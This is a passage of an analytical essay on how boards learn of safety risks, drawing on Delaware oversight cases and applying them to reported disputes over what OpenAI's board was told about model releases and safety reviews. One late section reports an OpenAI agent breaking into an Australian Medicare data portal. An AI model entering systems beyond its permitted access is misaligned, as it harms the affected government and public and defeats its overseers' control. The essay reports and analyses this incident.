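Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle. The decision to sue normally belongs to the company's board, because the company suffered the loss and would receive any damages. Shareholders can sue without asking the board only if they can show that too many directors cannot judge the matter impartially, usually because those directors would probably be liable themselves. Glasscock admitted to "a whiff of irony" in a court deciding whether it would be futile to ask a director to sue herself. Shareholders must also give specific facts at the outset, mostly from minutes and other records requested from the company. *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call* (Bongiorno, Perla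 and Lewis, 2025) describes an unusual case in which a bankruptcy administrator brought the oversight claims directly, and the court let them proceed.

### An ice cream maker without a food safety committee

Allen called an oversight claim possibly the hardest in corporate law to win, and for two decades few shareholders got far with one. The Delaware Supreme Court made it somewhat easier in 2019 in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice cream company Blue Bell Creameries. Listeria in the company's ice cream had killed three people. In the year before the outbreak, managers received ten reports of listeria that supposedly never reached the board, according to VanHofwegen's summary of the case.

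The lower court dismissed the suit, reasoning that the shareholder had questioned how well Blue Bell's reporting system worked, but not whether the company had one. The Supreme Court disagreed. JD Supra recounts that the directors had no food safety committee, no regular process for managers to keep them informed about food safety, and no schedule for discussing it. The directors replied that state and federal inspectors visited the plants. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the justices' answer that a company's compliance with its regulators does not imply that its board monitors safety.

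The court relied heavily on what was missing from the board's minutes. Minutes are meant to record what a board discusses, so a subject's absence from them is much better evidence that the board never discussed it than that somebody hid something.

The directors may have been misled as well as incurious. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court noted that managers had given the board some favorable information about food safety, but not the reports that contradicted it. The court was deciding only whether the suit could continue, so it took the shareholder's account as true.

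The case went to trial in February 2026, the first oversight claim to get that far. Blue Bell's vice president of operations testified that the company had found potential listeria in its products in 2011, and that Paul Kruse, then chief executive, stopped further testing and sold the ice cream (Kay, 2026, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*). If this is true, at least one director had reason to worry four years before the recall, because Kruse also sat on the board. He would also have deliberately avoided finding out more, though this would count as wilful blindness only if he thought contamination highly probable.

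Kruse testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports. He also described staff meetings twice a week, monthly board meetings with detailed minutes, and an "open door", according to *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (Kay, 2026). An open door helps only if employees will use it, and the interviews on organizational silence suggest that many would not. Even so, Bloomberg Law expected the directors to win because bad faith is so difficult to prove (*Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial*, 2026).

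### GM's five-million-dollar threshold

GM's directors missed the ignition switch defect mainly because of the company's reporting lines. One committee of in-house lawyers could approve settlements of up to $1.5 million, and another up to $5 million. Only larger ones went to the general counsel, Michael Millikin. In May 2013 outside lawyers in one lawsuit warned that a jury would almost certainly find the switch unreasonably dangerous. GM settled the lawsuit for $5 million, the most it could pay without Millikin's approval, and neither he nor the board saw the warning.

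A settlement exactly at the limit looks suspicious because someone could have chosen the figure to keep the case from Millikin, but the amount alone doesn't prove that. The shareholders mainly objected to the rule itself, arguing that the board should have required staff to report serious defects and warnings of punitive damages regardless of the settlement amount. Valukas had found that no such requirement existed.

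GM had a system for telling the board about risk. In 2010 the board created a Finance and Risk Committee and the position of chief risk officer. The committee reviewed a list of the company's top 25 risks, which included "quality", meaning defects serious enough to cause a large recall. Directors also received summaries of customers' complaint letters. The board then made the system less specialized. In November 2011 it gave the chief risk officer's duties to the general auditor, who the shareholders said would now be auditing himself. In August 2012 it abolished the committee and moved its work to the Audit Committee.

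Glasscock dismissed the suit in June 2015. He treated the reorganization as an ordinary business decision and found that the Audit Committee had continued to review risks. In his reading, the shareholders were complaining that GM should have had a better system, not that it had none. He also found that they had not identified any warning that the system was failing. He saw a "critical difference" between a board that does not receive information and one that consciously disregards red flags. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling the following February, in *In Re General Motors Company* (2016).

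The distinction is fair to directors whose staff keep things from them. But it also means that, once a company has some reporting system, its directors are safer from this kind of lawsuit if alarming reports get lost than if they reach the board, because directors can't ignore a warning they never receive. The shareholders tried to get around this by arguing that the "GM nod" was so common among managers that it had probably reached the board too. Glasscock did not think the documents supported that.

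Better questions might still have helped. A presentation at a committee meeting in March 2012 listed quality problems that killed or injured customers among the events that could expose GM to risk. The shareholders complained that no director asked why customers were dying. GM's investigators connected the switch with the airbags that spring, so a director who asked for a list of unexplained deaths might have learned of the link within weeks. The board's chairman, Theodore Solso, later said that the directors "should have known earlier", which amounts to admitting poor oversight but not bad faith.

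GM's directors might have had a harder time defending their oversight if their case had come after the Blue Bell decision, because the Delaware Supreme Court looked for specific board attention to the company's most important safety risk. It is unclear whether a general list of risks that included "quality" would have been enough.

### Boeing before and after

Two years after the Blue Bell decision, a similar shareholder claim against Boeing's directors survived a motion to dismiss. Zurn (2021), in *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig*, held that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach. Before the Lion Air crash, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and the board had no regular process for hearing about it. After that crash, the directors allegedly ignored red flags about the plane until the second crash (The D&O Diary, *Del. Court Substantially Denies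 Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion*, 2021).

Boeing's executives sometimes mentioned safety to the board, but the problem was that they decided when. Zurn also inferred bad faith from Boeing's public statements. A director had described prompt and active monitoring by the board that, according to the complaint, never took place. Falsely claiming to have done this work suggests knowing that it should have been done, which is what the shareholders had to show.

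The parties settled, so no court ruled on whether these allegations were true. Boeing received $237.5 million under the settlement and had to make several reforms, including creating an independent Aerospace Safety Committee and having at least three directors with relevant expertise.

The reforms soon came up in another lawsuit. On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, injuring eight people. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts from it during a repair without recording the removal, and never put them back. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on August 13, 2026.

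By then the directors were hearing about airplane safety at every board meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders wrote 95 pages about what the directors had received, including reports on inexperienced workers, defective parts and debris left inside planes, and argued that nearly every report was a red flag. Boeing's side answered that the term loses its meaning if it applies to everything.

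Zurn gave three reasons for rejecting the shareholders' argument. Many of the reports described business risks, such as a shortage of experienced workers, rather than violations of the law. Delaware courts treat the two differently because directors may decide how much business risk to accept but may not decide to break the law. Other reports described problems unrelated to the door plug. The reports that did describe violations also described what managers were doing about them.

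Her third reason is the most debatable. Boeing employees sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. In 2022, the board's Audit Committee read about new training and other measures to prevent this. In 2023, it read that the problem was as common as in 2021 and that the measures had "not yet" brought meaningful improvement. A skeptical director would probably have wanted more than another list of measures. But the law protects directors who respond honestly to a warning, even if their response fails, and the shareholders could not show that the directors had stopped trying.

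Boeing's directors may not have known about the missing records of removed parts. The FAA had taken action against Boeing over its removal policy several times since 2019. The reports to the directors mentioned letters and notices from the FAA, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what these were about. If they did not know, a summary had left out the detail most relevant to the missing bolts, as happened with O-ring temperatures at NASA. The board could still have missed that detail even though it was now asking questions.

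Commentators read the decision as a return to stricter standards. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* takes this view in its title, and *Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes that Delaware courts had seemed more open to such claims for some years. But the facts had also changed. The same judge had ruled for the shareholders when the board had no safety committee.

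### Executives who keep things from the board

For a long time, Delaware law covered oversight by executives much less than oversight by directors, who depend on them. In January, 2023, Judge Travis Laster ruled in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that executives have a duty of oversight too. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, of ignoring sexual harassment and taking part in it. Laster reasoned that relevant information can reach a board in time only if the executives who run the company gather it and pass it on.

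A chief executive's duty covers the whole company. Other executives mainly have to watch their own areas, although any of them might have to report a sufficiently serious warning. Executives, like directors, are liable only for bad faith. An executive who knows that a report is a serious warning and does not pass it on may have breached this duty, but dropping a report after misjudging it is not a breach.

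The ruling did not help the McDonald's shareholders much. Five weeks later the court dismissed the rest of the lawsuit, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports. Once the claims against the directors had failed, the directors were free to decide whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst. So it is usually up to the board to enforce an executive's duty to inform it, and it can do so only after discovering that he withheld something.

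The case closest to outright concealment from a board is a January 2026 decision about the real estate company eXp World Holdings. Shareholders alleged that its chief executive, Glenn Sanford, had covered up sexual assaults, refused to report them to the board, and retaliated against the person who did. The court found it reasonably conceivable that he had done this for selfish reasons and had breached his duty of loyalty, according to Mondaq's *Court of Chancery Opens the Door for Expanded Caremark Liability*. The allegations were still unproven, as in the other early rulings.

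Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) explains that Chancellor Kathleen McCormick let claims go ahead against certain directors as well as executives. The claims against the directors went ahead because information about the misconduct had reached them anyway. So a chief executive can hide a danger from a board that learns of it from someone else and still does nothing. The directors could not then defend themselves by saying that the chief executive had not told them, even though that would be true.

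### Decisions and facts

Arguments about what a board should have heard often confuse the decisions that need the board's approval with the facts that the chief executive must report even if the board has nothing to approve.

Boeing has rules for bringing decisions to its board and for keeping the board informed. The board approved a $100 million investment in Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that built the plane's fuselage, and later voted on buying the whole company. Executives are also supposed to tell the directors about a significant safety incident within 24 hours if practicable, even if there is nothing to vote on.

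The head of the battery company may have full authority to launch a new pack, in which case he bypasses no one by launching it without a vote. But that doesn't excuse keeping quiet about the three hot packs, because the directors might have wanted to limit his authority if they had known. If the rules do require board approval, he could ask for it and still leave the temperatures out of his presentation. The directors would then decide without knowing the most important fact.

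A company can list the decisions that need a board vote, such as mergers and large investments, but it can't list in advance every alarming measurement the board should hear about. A chief executive clearly has to report what a company rule covers, answer directors' questions truthfully, and correct anything false he has told them. In other cases, a useful test is whether he expects the directors to intervene if they find out. If he keeps quiet for that reason, he is suppressing the finding. If it never occurs to him that they would care, he may have poor judgment, or the board may never have told him what it cares about.

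Reporting everything to the board would not solve the problem, because directors with a thousand pages to read will miss things. A board can reduce the guesswork about what to report by naming a few subjects on which it always wants to hear bad news, and by having someone other than the chief executive report on them.

Directors who no longer trust the chief executive's reports don't need to prove concealment before they act. In April 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld the firing of Arthur Demoulas, who ran the Market Basket supermarkets (*DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, 2026). Laster, the judge in the McDonald's case, wrote that three directors had "rationally concluded" that Demoulas's long resistance to oversight, among other things, threatened the company, according to *Attorneys reflect on Delaware court's backing of Market Basket CEO firing* (2026). The presumption of good faith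 that protects directors who missed a danger also protects them when they dismiss an executive.

### A board whose purpose is safety

The directors in all these cases answered to shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their loyalty to its stated purpose. If that purpose includes safety, more facts matter to the board. Directors of a business that obeys the law may reasonably treat a small chance of harming outsiders as one drawback among several, but for a nonprofit board with a safety mission, the same chance may affect whether the organization should be doing the work at all. The chief executive of such a nonprofit therefore has less reason to treat a safety question as a routine operational matter.

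The distinction between business risk and legal risk also works poorly for a board with a safety mission. Zurn could set aside many of the reports to Boeing's directors because they did not describe illegal conduct. But a new technology may be dangerous long before any law regulates it, and such a board has to watch for that danger anyway.

Enforcement of directors' duties is usually weaker at American nonprofits than at companies. The shareholders of GM and Boeing could demand board records and sue, and much of what outsiders know about those boards comes from their lawsuits. At a nonprofit, that role generally falls to a state attorney general, who has many other organizations to supervise, so the directors are largely responsible for keeping themselves informed. When the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit lost confidence in what their chief executive told them in 2023, their strongest power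 was to dismiss him.

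## Reports that OpenAI's board was not told of safety-relevant decisions

When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, they accused him of a lack of candor but gave the public no examples. Examples came out later, from Helen Toner on a podcast in 2024, from the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey in 2025, and from former directors and executives who testified in the spring of 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in Oakland, California. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Four of the examples concern the release of a model or its safety review.

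Three of these four involve the Deployment Safety Board, the panel that reviewed models before release. Accounts of Hagey's reporting refer to a joint safety board or committee with Microsoft, which appears to be the same panel. The board of directors, not this panel, had power over Altman's job.

Altman was on the board, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The complaint that the board did not know something therefore means that the outside directors did not know it.

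### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner said in her podcast interview that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated the account in a recorded deposition that jurors watched on May 6, 2026. The Daily Journal quoted her as saying, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things."

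Toner's account is first-hand, and two other former directors support it. Tasha McCauley discussed the launch as one of the things Altman had not told the board, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Shivon Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she may not be impartial, but Toner had said much the same two years before the trial.

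The outside directors almost certainly did not hear about the ChatGPT launch in advance. A risk finding that anyone kept from them is much harder to identify. In the reported testimony, none of the three described a test result or an internal warning about ChatGPT. Executives may have thought the launch too minor to mention. The Atlantic reported that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. One employee recalled a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT, in which the highest guess was 100,000.

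OpenAI announced the launch publicly, which also counts somewhat against a plan to keep the directors ignorant. But an executive who wanted to avoid a debate would need to keep them uninformed only until launch day, when it would be too late to postpone. If Altman kept quiet because he expected the directors to object, he withheld the news deliberately. Their testimony that they were not told does not establish that this was his reason.

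If the directors complained as strongly as Zilis remembers, Altman knew from then on that they wanted to hear about releases, so the innocent explanation could account only for the first time they weren't told.

### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch reported that Rosie Campbell, a former member of an OpenAI team that studied the risks of more advanced AI, described the incident at the trial.

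Altman did not tell the directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes Hagey's reporting. Windows Central, citing the same reporting, adds that an outside director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting Altman had attended. Hagey interviewed dozens of insiders, as Al-Sibai notes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, so the story may have several sources, but outsiders cannot easily tell which of them knew about the test directly.

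The summaries differ on Altman's role in the test. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run it without approval. The other two say only that Microsoft ran it and that Altman did not inform the directors. If he gave permission, he knew about the test before it began. If Microsoft acted alone, he may have found out weeks later, possibly after the board meeting, in which case he did not withhold it at the meeting.

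Campbell did not think the model presented a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Mowshowitz takes the danger more seriously. He argues that the results of the experiment entered the training data for later models, and so may have permanently affected all future AI systems. But his argument depends on what happened after the release, so nobody could have reported it to the directors beforehand.

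Even if the model was fairly harmless, the fact that a partner had bypassed the safety review was itself a risk finding. Suppose a distributor sells a company's battery packs in one city before the test laboratory has examined them, and none overheats. The laboratory has still learned that packs can reach customers untested, which is evidence of a serious risk because the next batch may be worse. The company's directors should hear about this, and the directors of a nonprofit with a safety mission had an even stronger claim to hear about the bypassed review.

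The directors learned of the test because an employee told one of them. So this was not organizational silence, at least on that employee's part. The warning eventually reached people with power to act, but the official route through the chief executive failed. Altman was at the meeting and had an opportunity to tell the directors, but his presence does not show that he knew about the test by then. If he did know, it is hard to believe that he thought it too trivial to mention. He also had an obvious reason to avoid a dispute about Microsoft, on which OpenAI depended for money and computing power, though that motive alone proves little.

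### Three features and one approval

In the winter of 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors that the safety panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This is the only one of the four cases in which Altman allegedly told the directors something false. In the others, he either failed to mention something to them or misinformed another executive.

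Toner seems to be the main source of the allegation. Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman* reports that she also accused Altman more generally of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. She could know directly what he told the directors. No one has reported that she was on the safety panel, so she probably had to rely on documents or panel members to learn what it decided. This part of the allegation should be easy to verify, because the panel presumably keeps a list of the features it approves.

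A claim that a particular panel had approved three features is the kind of specific false assurance that counted heavily in the example of 100 companies. But its strength as evidence depends on how often an honest executive would make the same mistake, and Altman may have been unusually likely to make it.

The best evidence for this comes from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. In a document dated September 30, 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman, she complained that he often told her some project or person was moving too slowly but also, in apparent conflict with this, that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. She advised him to come to her for information (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). A chief executive who followed projects that loosely might well say "three" when the panel had approved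 one feature and was still considering two.

The same document suggests a motive for saying it deliberately. Murati complained of constant pressure to do everything quickly. She also wrote that OpenAI's most often cited goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman thought it did not matter how the company got there. An executive in that much of a hurry would not want directors to delay a product over two missing approvals.

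Carelessness would be only a partial defense. Altman would not have been hiding anything, but if he knew that he had not checked, he was reckless to give the directors a number, since they had no reason to ask further once they heard it.

The reason the other two features lacked approval also matters. If the panel had reviewed them and refused approval, the directors were told the opposite of a risk finding. If the panel had not yet reviewed them, there was no finding to suppress, but the directors believed a safety check had happened when it had not. Altman's statement would clearly meet all four conditions for deliberate suppression only if the panel had refused approval and he knew it. This allegation is still the most likely to meet them, because it involves a specific false statement to people entitled to the truth.

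### What Altman told Murati about the lawyers

The fourth allegation involves a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department did not think a new model needed to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said "No," according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026).

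She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. "What Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing," she testified. To be safe, she made sure the panel reviewed the model.

The GPT-4 Turbo episode is separate from the test in India, though both involve a version of GPT-4 and the same panel. In India, Microsoft released a model before the panel reviewed it, and Altman did not tell the outside directors. With GPT-4 Turbo, Altman allegedly misinformed Murati, but by her account the review took place.

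Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the jury a different version when he asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. Schizer, an expert witness for Musk at $1,500 an hour, based his opinion on the facts as Molo described them and had no firsthand knowledge of the release.

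Murati's account is better evidence on this point because she was responsible for the technology and testified to what she did herself, whereas a lawyer's assumption is not evidence. Both versions could be partly right if the panel reviewed the model only after its release, but Peters' report of Murati's testimony gives no dates. The panel's records should settle this too.

If Murati is right about the review, no unreviewed model reached the public, and it is doubtful that any risk finding was lost. A false claim about the lawyers could still have been an attempt to prevent a finding. Suppose the head of the battery company falsely tells the laboratory that the lawyers have excused a new pack from testing. He prevents the laboratory from learning whether the pack overheats, though he has no test result to hide. This is close to wilful blindness, but the legal test would also require him to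 believe that the pack was probably dangerous. Murati does not appear to have said that Altman believed this about GPT-4 Turbo. Mowshowitz, who is very critical of Altman, thinks that skipping the review "was not crazy" and objects to the lie about the lawyers.

It is also uncertain whether Altman lied. Murati called the difference between him and Kwon a "misalignment". Her "No" shows that she considered Altman's statement untrue, but Altman could have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon could have given him a vaguer answer than he gave Murati. A note or message from Kwon to Altman would be the best evidence, because it would show what Kwon had told Altman before Altman spoke to Murati.

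### The four questions

The answers are different for each allegation, and several depend on facts that only OpenAI's records could establish.

| | Did anyone believe there was a danger? | Did they say so? | Did it reach the outside directors? | Did someone who knew stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch | The directors' reported testimony describes no specific warning | No sign of it | They learned of the launch from Twitter | Only if Altman expected them to object |
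| India | Campbell saw little danger in the model, but more in skipping reviews | An employee told a director | Yes, but not through Altman | Only if Altman knew by the board meeting |
| Three features | Possibly, since two lacked approval | Perhaps within the safety panel | Only when Toner found out | Yes, if the panel had refused two and Altman knew |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Murati described none | She insisted on a review | Sutskever told them about the dispute | Altman may have tried to prevent the review |

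The evidence about OpenAI is weakest on whether anyone covered up a known danger. At NASA, GM and Boeing, somebody had evidence of the danger, such as a measurement, a damaged part or a simulator test. The OpenAI allegations are mostly about whether people followed a safety procedure and told the truth about it, which can still matter a great deal in the long run.

### Witnesses with a common source

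The evidence on GPT-4 Turbo comes from fewer independent witnesses than it seems to. Besides Murati's deposition, there is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the outside directors in 2023, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". One section is titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In his own deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that all the screenshots in that section, and most or all of those in the rest of the memo, had come from Murati.

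Sutskever had not asked Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, and he admitted he had only thought he knew Altman's position on it. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people the memo named, he said it had not occurred to him. To his knowledge, no other director had spoken to them either. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

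Suppose an account like Murati's is three times as likely if Altman made a false statement as if he did not. Three independent accounts would multiply the odds of a false statement by 27, but if the second and third people are only repeating the first, the three accounts together would multiply the odds by only 3. News reports that repeat the same testimony don't raise the odds further either. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), for example, relied on The Verge's report of the same deposition. Kwon could be an independent second witness.

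The other allegations depend much less on Murati. Three directors described the ChatGPT launch from their own experience, and Toner found the discrepancy over the three features herself. But Field reported that Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. The directors may therefore have interpreted Altman's earlier omissions more harshly after reading the memo.

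Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives her some interest in damaging Altman. But she wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023, pressed the directors to justify firing him, and was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding that he return. That makes it less likely that she invented the story to get rid of him. Toner called her "remarkably passive" after the firing and complained that she would not tell her staff how much she had contributed to it.

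Murati also described her complaint as "completely management related". Her issue with Altman was "about Sam creating chaos", not about safety, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. This is a good reason not to present her as a whistleblower about a dangerous model, but the conduct is still relevant to safety. Bensinger and Babu (2026) quote her concern about "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". If a chief executive does this, even if only to avoid arguments, the organization cannot rely on what he says about a safety review.

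Toner, McCauley and Sutskever also have reputations to defend, because many people blamed them for nearly destroying the company. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened, and was waiting until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. He was therefore not neutral when he collected the screenshots, though this does not make his evidence false.

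The most useful evidence about Altman's intentions may come from a dispute unrelated to any model. In October 2023, Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with that of its competitor Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's account of Hagey's reporting, Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, but McCauley had said no such thing. A false report of a colleague's demand is less likely to be an honest mistake than a miscount of approved features. If the story is accurate, Altman was willing to mislead one director about another, which makes a deliberate falsehood about the three features more plausible. However, people who lie about office politics do not necessarily lie about safety.

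Former employees' silence before 2024 is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI's exit agreements included a clause under which people who criticized the company could lose their vested shares. Hetzner reported that Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he had not known about the clause but should have. As with the three features, the best defense of Altman's honesty is that he did not know what his company was doing.

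### The replies from Altman and WilmerHale

Altman testified on May 12, 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers confronted him with what Murati, Sutskever and Toner had said. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." A general denial like this is weak evidence either way, and an explanation of where the number three came from would be much more useful.

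Toner said on the podcast that Altman could "always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", and that after years of this the four directors who fired him could no longer believe him. Directors can reasonably use such a pattern to decide whether to keep a chief executive, but it is less reliable as evidence of what happened on a particular occasion. Repeated innocent explanations are suspicious, but an executive who was disorganized rather than deceptive would also have to give many of them.

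The law firm WilmerHale, which a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired in December 2023, was better placed than anyone else to settle these questions. It conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of a few paragraphs, which does not mention any of the four episodes. Fortune (2024) noted that the summary also did not explain what the loss of trust "stemmed from".

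According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the directors' public statement had accurately described their reasons for firing Altman. This means they sincerely thought he had not been candid, but it does not establish that they were right. WilmerHale also found that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Toner had likewise denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors. Yet TechCrunch counts the test in India among the warning signs that led them to act. These accounts are compatible if the directors cared about the test mainly because Altman had not told them about it.

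The summary supports Altman more clearly on procedure. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond to their concerns. Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. If the directors had asked Altman about the three features and Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and recorded the answers, there might be much less dispute now.

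OpenAI's decision to keep the full findings private is weak evidence that they were mixed, because a report that cleared Altman on each point would have helped him. But companies often keep such reports confidential to protect witnesses or to avoid helping people who might sue them, and Musk had sued OpenAI a week before the summary appeared. Keeping the report private also prevents anyone outside OpenAI from checking WilmerHale's work. GM published Valukas's report, which allowed critics to point to missing interviews and unexamined claims.

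The trial did not resolve the four allegations, because the jury rejected Musk's claims as filed too late. Even a ruling on the substance of his claims might have left the allegations unresolved, because the main question would have been whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Jurors could have answered that without agreeing on what Altman had told Murati about the lawyers.

### The Medicare portal

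In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

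The dates alone do not establish concealment, although a delay of about three months looks like it. They do not show when anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach, which employees knew, or whether they told the directors. An agent's actions can be recorded in a log that no one has read. The company then has the evidence, in the sense in which the Bank of New England knew about its customer's withdrawals, but nobody is withholding it. If an engineer read the log in June and sent it to a team that was busy with other incidents, the failure was in escalation. If a manager understood what had happened and decided that the Australians should not hear of it yet, he suppressed a risk finding, even if he meant to tell them later.

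The third possibility would be hard to justify. The need to keep a security flaw from attackers can excuse a delay in telling the public, but not in telling the government whose portal the agent entered. The government needed to know so it could secure the portal and find out what the agent had seen.

OpenAI could have told its directors promptly but delayed telling the Australian government, in which case the directors would share responsibility for the delay. It could also have told the government first and left the directors to read about the event in the news. To find out which happened, an investigator would need the date staff classified the event as a breach, the messages that followed, and the papers for that summer's board meetings. These records would also show whether anyone proposed telling the government earlier and who decided against it.

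OpenAI largely controls whether outsiders see such records. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The article is about OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust". According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the researchers said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI defended its decision.

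OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, but the researchers could still be right about their effect. In Morrison and Milliken's theory, employees learn from what happens to their colleagues, and most of the staff will know only that some people who worked on safety lost their jobs. If they conclude that speaking up is dangerous, they may not report the next risk to a manager at all.

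Outsiders know as much as they do about OpenAI's board because the directors fired the chief executive and one of the company's founders later sued. Outside directors at another AI developer might be told just as little without anyone having to testify about it. The absence of similar allegations about a company is therefore weak evidence that its board is better informed.

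## Which remedies fit which failure

Each of the industrial disasters led to reforms, but most address one kind of failure and do little about the others, and some can make another kind worse.

### Penalties for hiding and penalties for mistakes

A penalty can influence someone who is deciding whether to hide a finding. Suppose hiding the three hot packs is worth $1 million to the battery company, and the regulator has a 50% chance of finding out. A $1 million fine would cost the company $500,000 on average, so hiding the packs would still be profitable. The fine would have to exceed $2 million to make it unprofitable. Boeing's 2021 criminal penalty only matched what the company thought it had saved on simulator training. By itself, a penalty of that size deters only a company that is sure to be caught. The crashes cost Boeing far more in other ways, but a manager who doesn't expect a crash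 won't count those costs.

The threat of punishment doesn't change the behavior of a group that sincerely believes its product is safe, because the group isn't concealing anything. But it can make frightened staff less likely to report problems. An engineer who wired the packs wrongly has more reason to hide the results if the company fires people for mistakes.

Denmark tested the opposite approach in 2001, when a new law let air traffic controllers report their own errors confidentially and without punishment. Peter Nørbjerg (2003), of the Danish air traffic service Naviair, reported that controllers filed 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. Errors can't have increased 65-fold in a year, so most of the new reports must describe events that controllers would previously not have reported. But the law also made reporting compulsory and allowed punishment for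 failing to report, so the figures don't isolate the effect of not punishing errors.

Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that better-led nursing teams at two hospitals had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to discuss mistakes. She had expected these teams to make fewer errors. She studied only a handful of teams, and the result is a correlation.

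It also matters who receives the reports. The FAA started a confidential reporting program for pilots in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the program the next year.

The Danish law protected people who reported an error and threatened those who concealed one. A company that faces both silence and suppression could copy this by letting the engineer keep her job if she reports her wiring mistake within a few days, and by dismissing the manager who removes the results.

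### Duties to disclose

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about a new airliner, including the workings and failure modes of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The rule was clearly written with MCAS in mind. Under it, Boeing would probably have had to share the 10-second simulator test. It would have changed less for the two technical pilots, who already had to tell the FAA about changes to the system.

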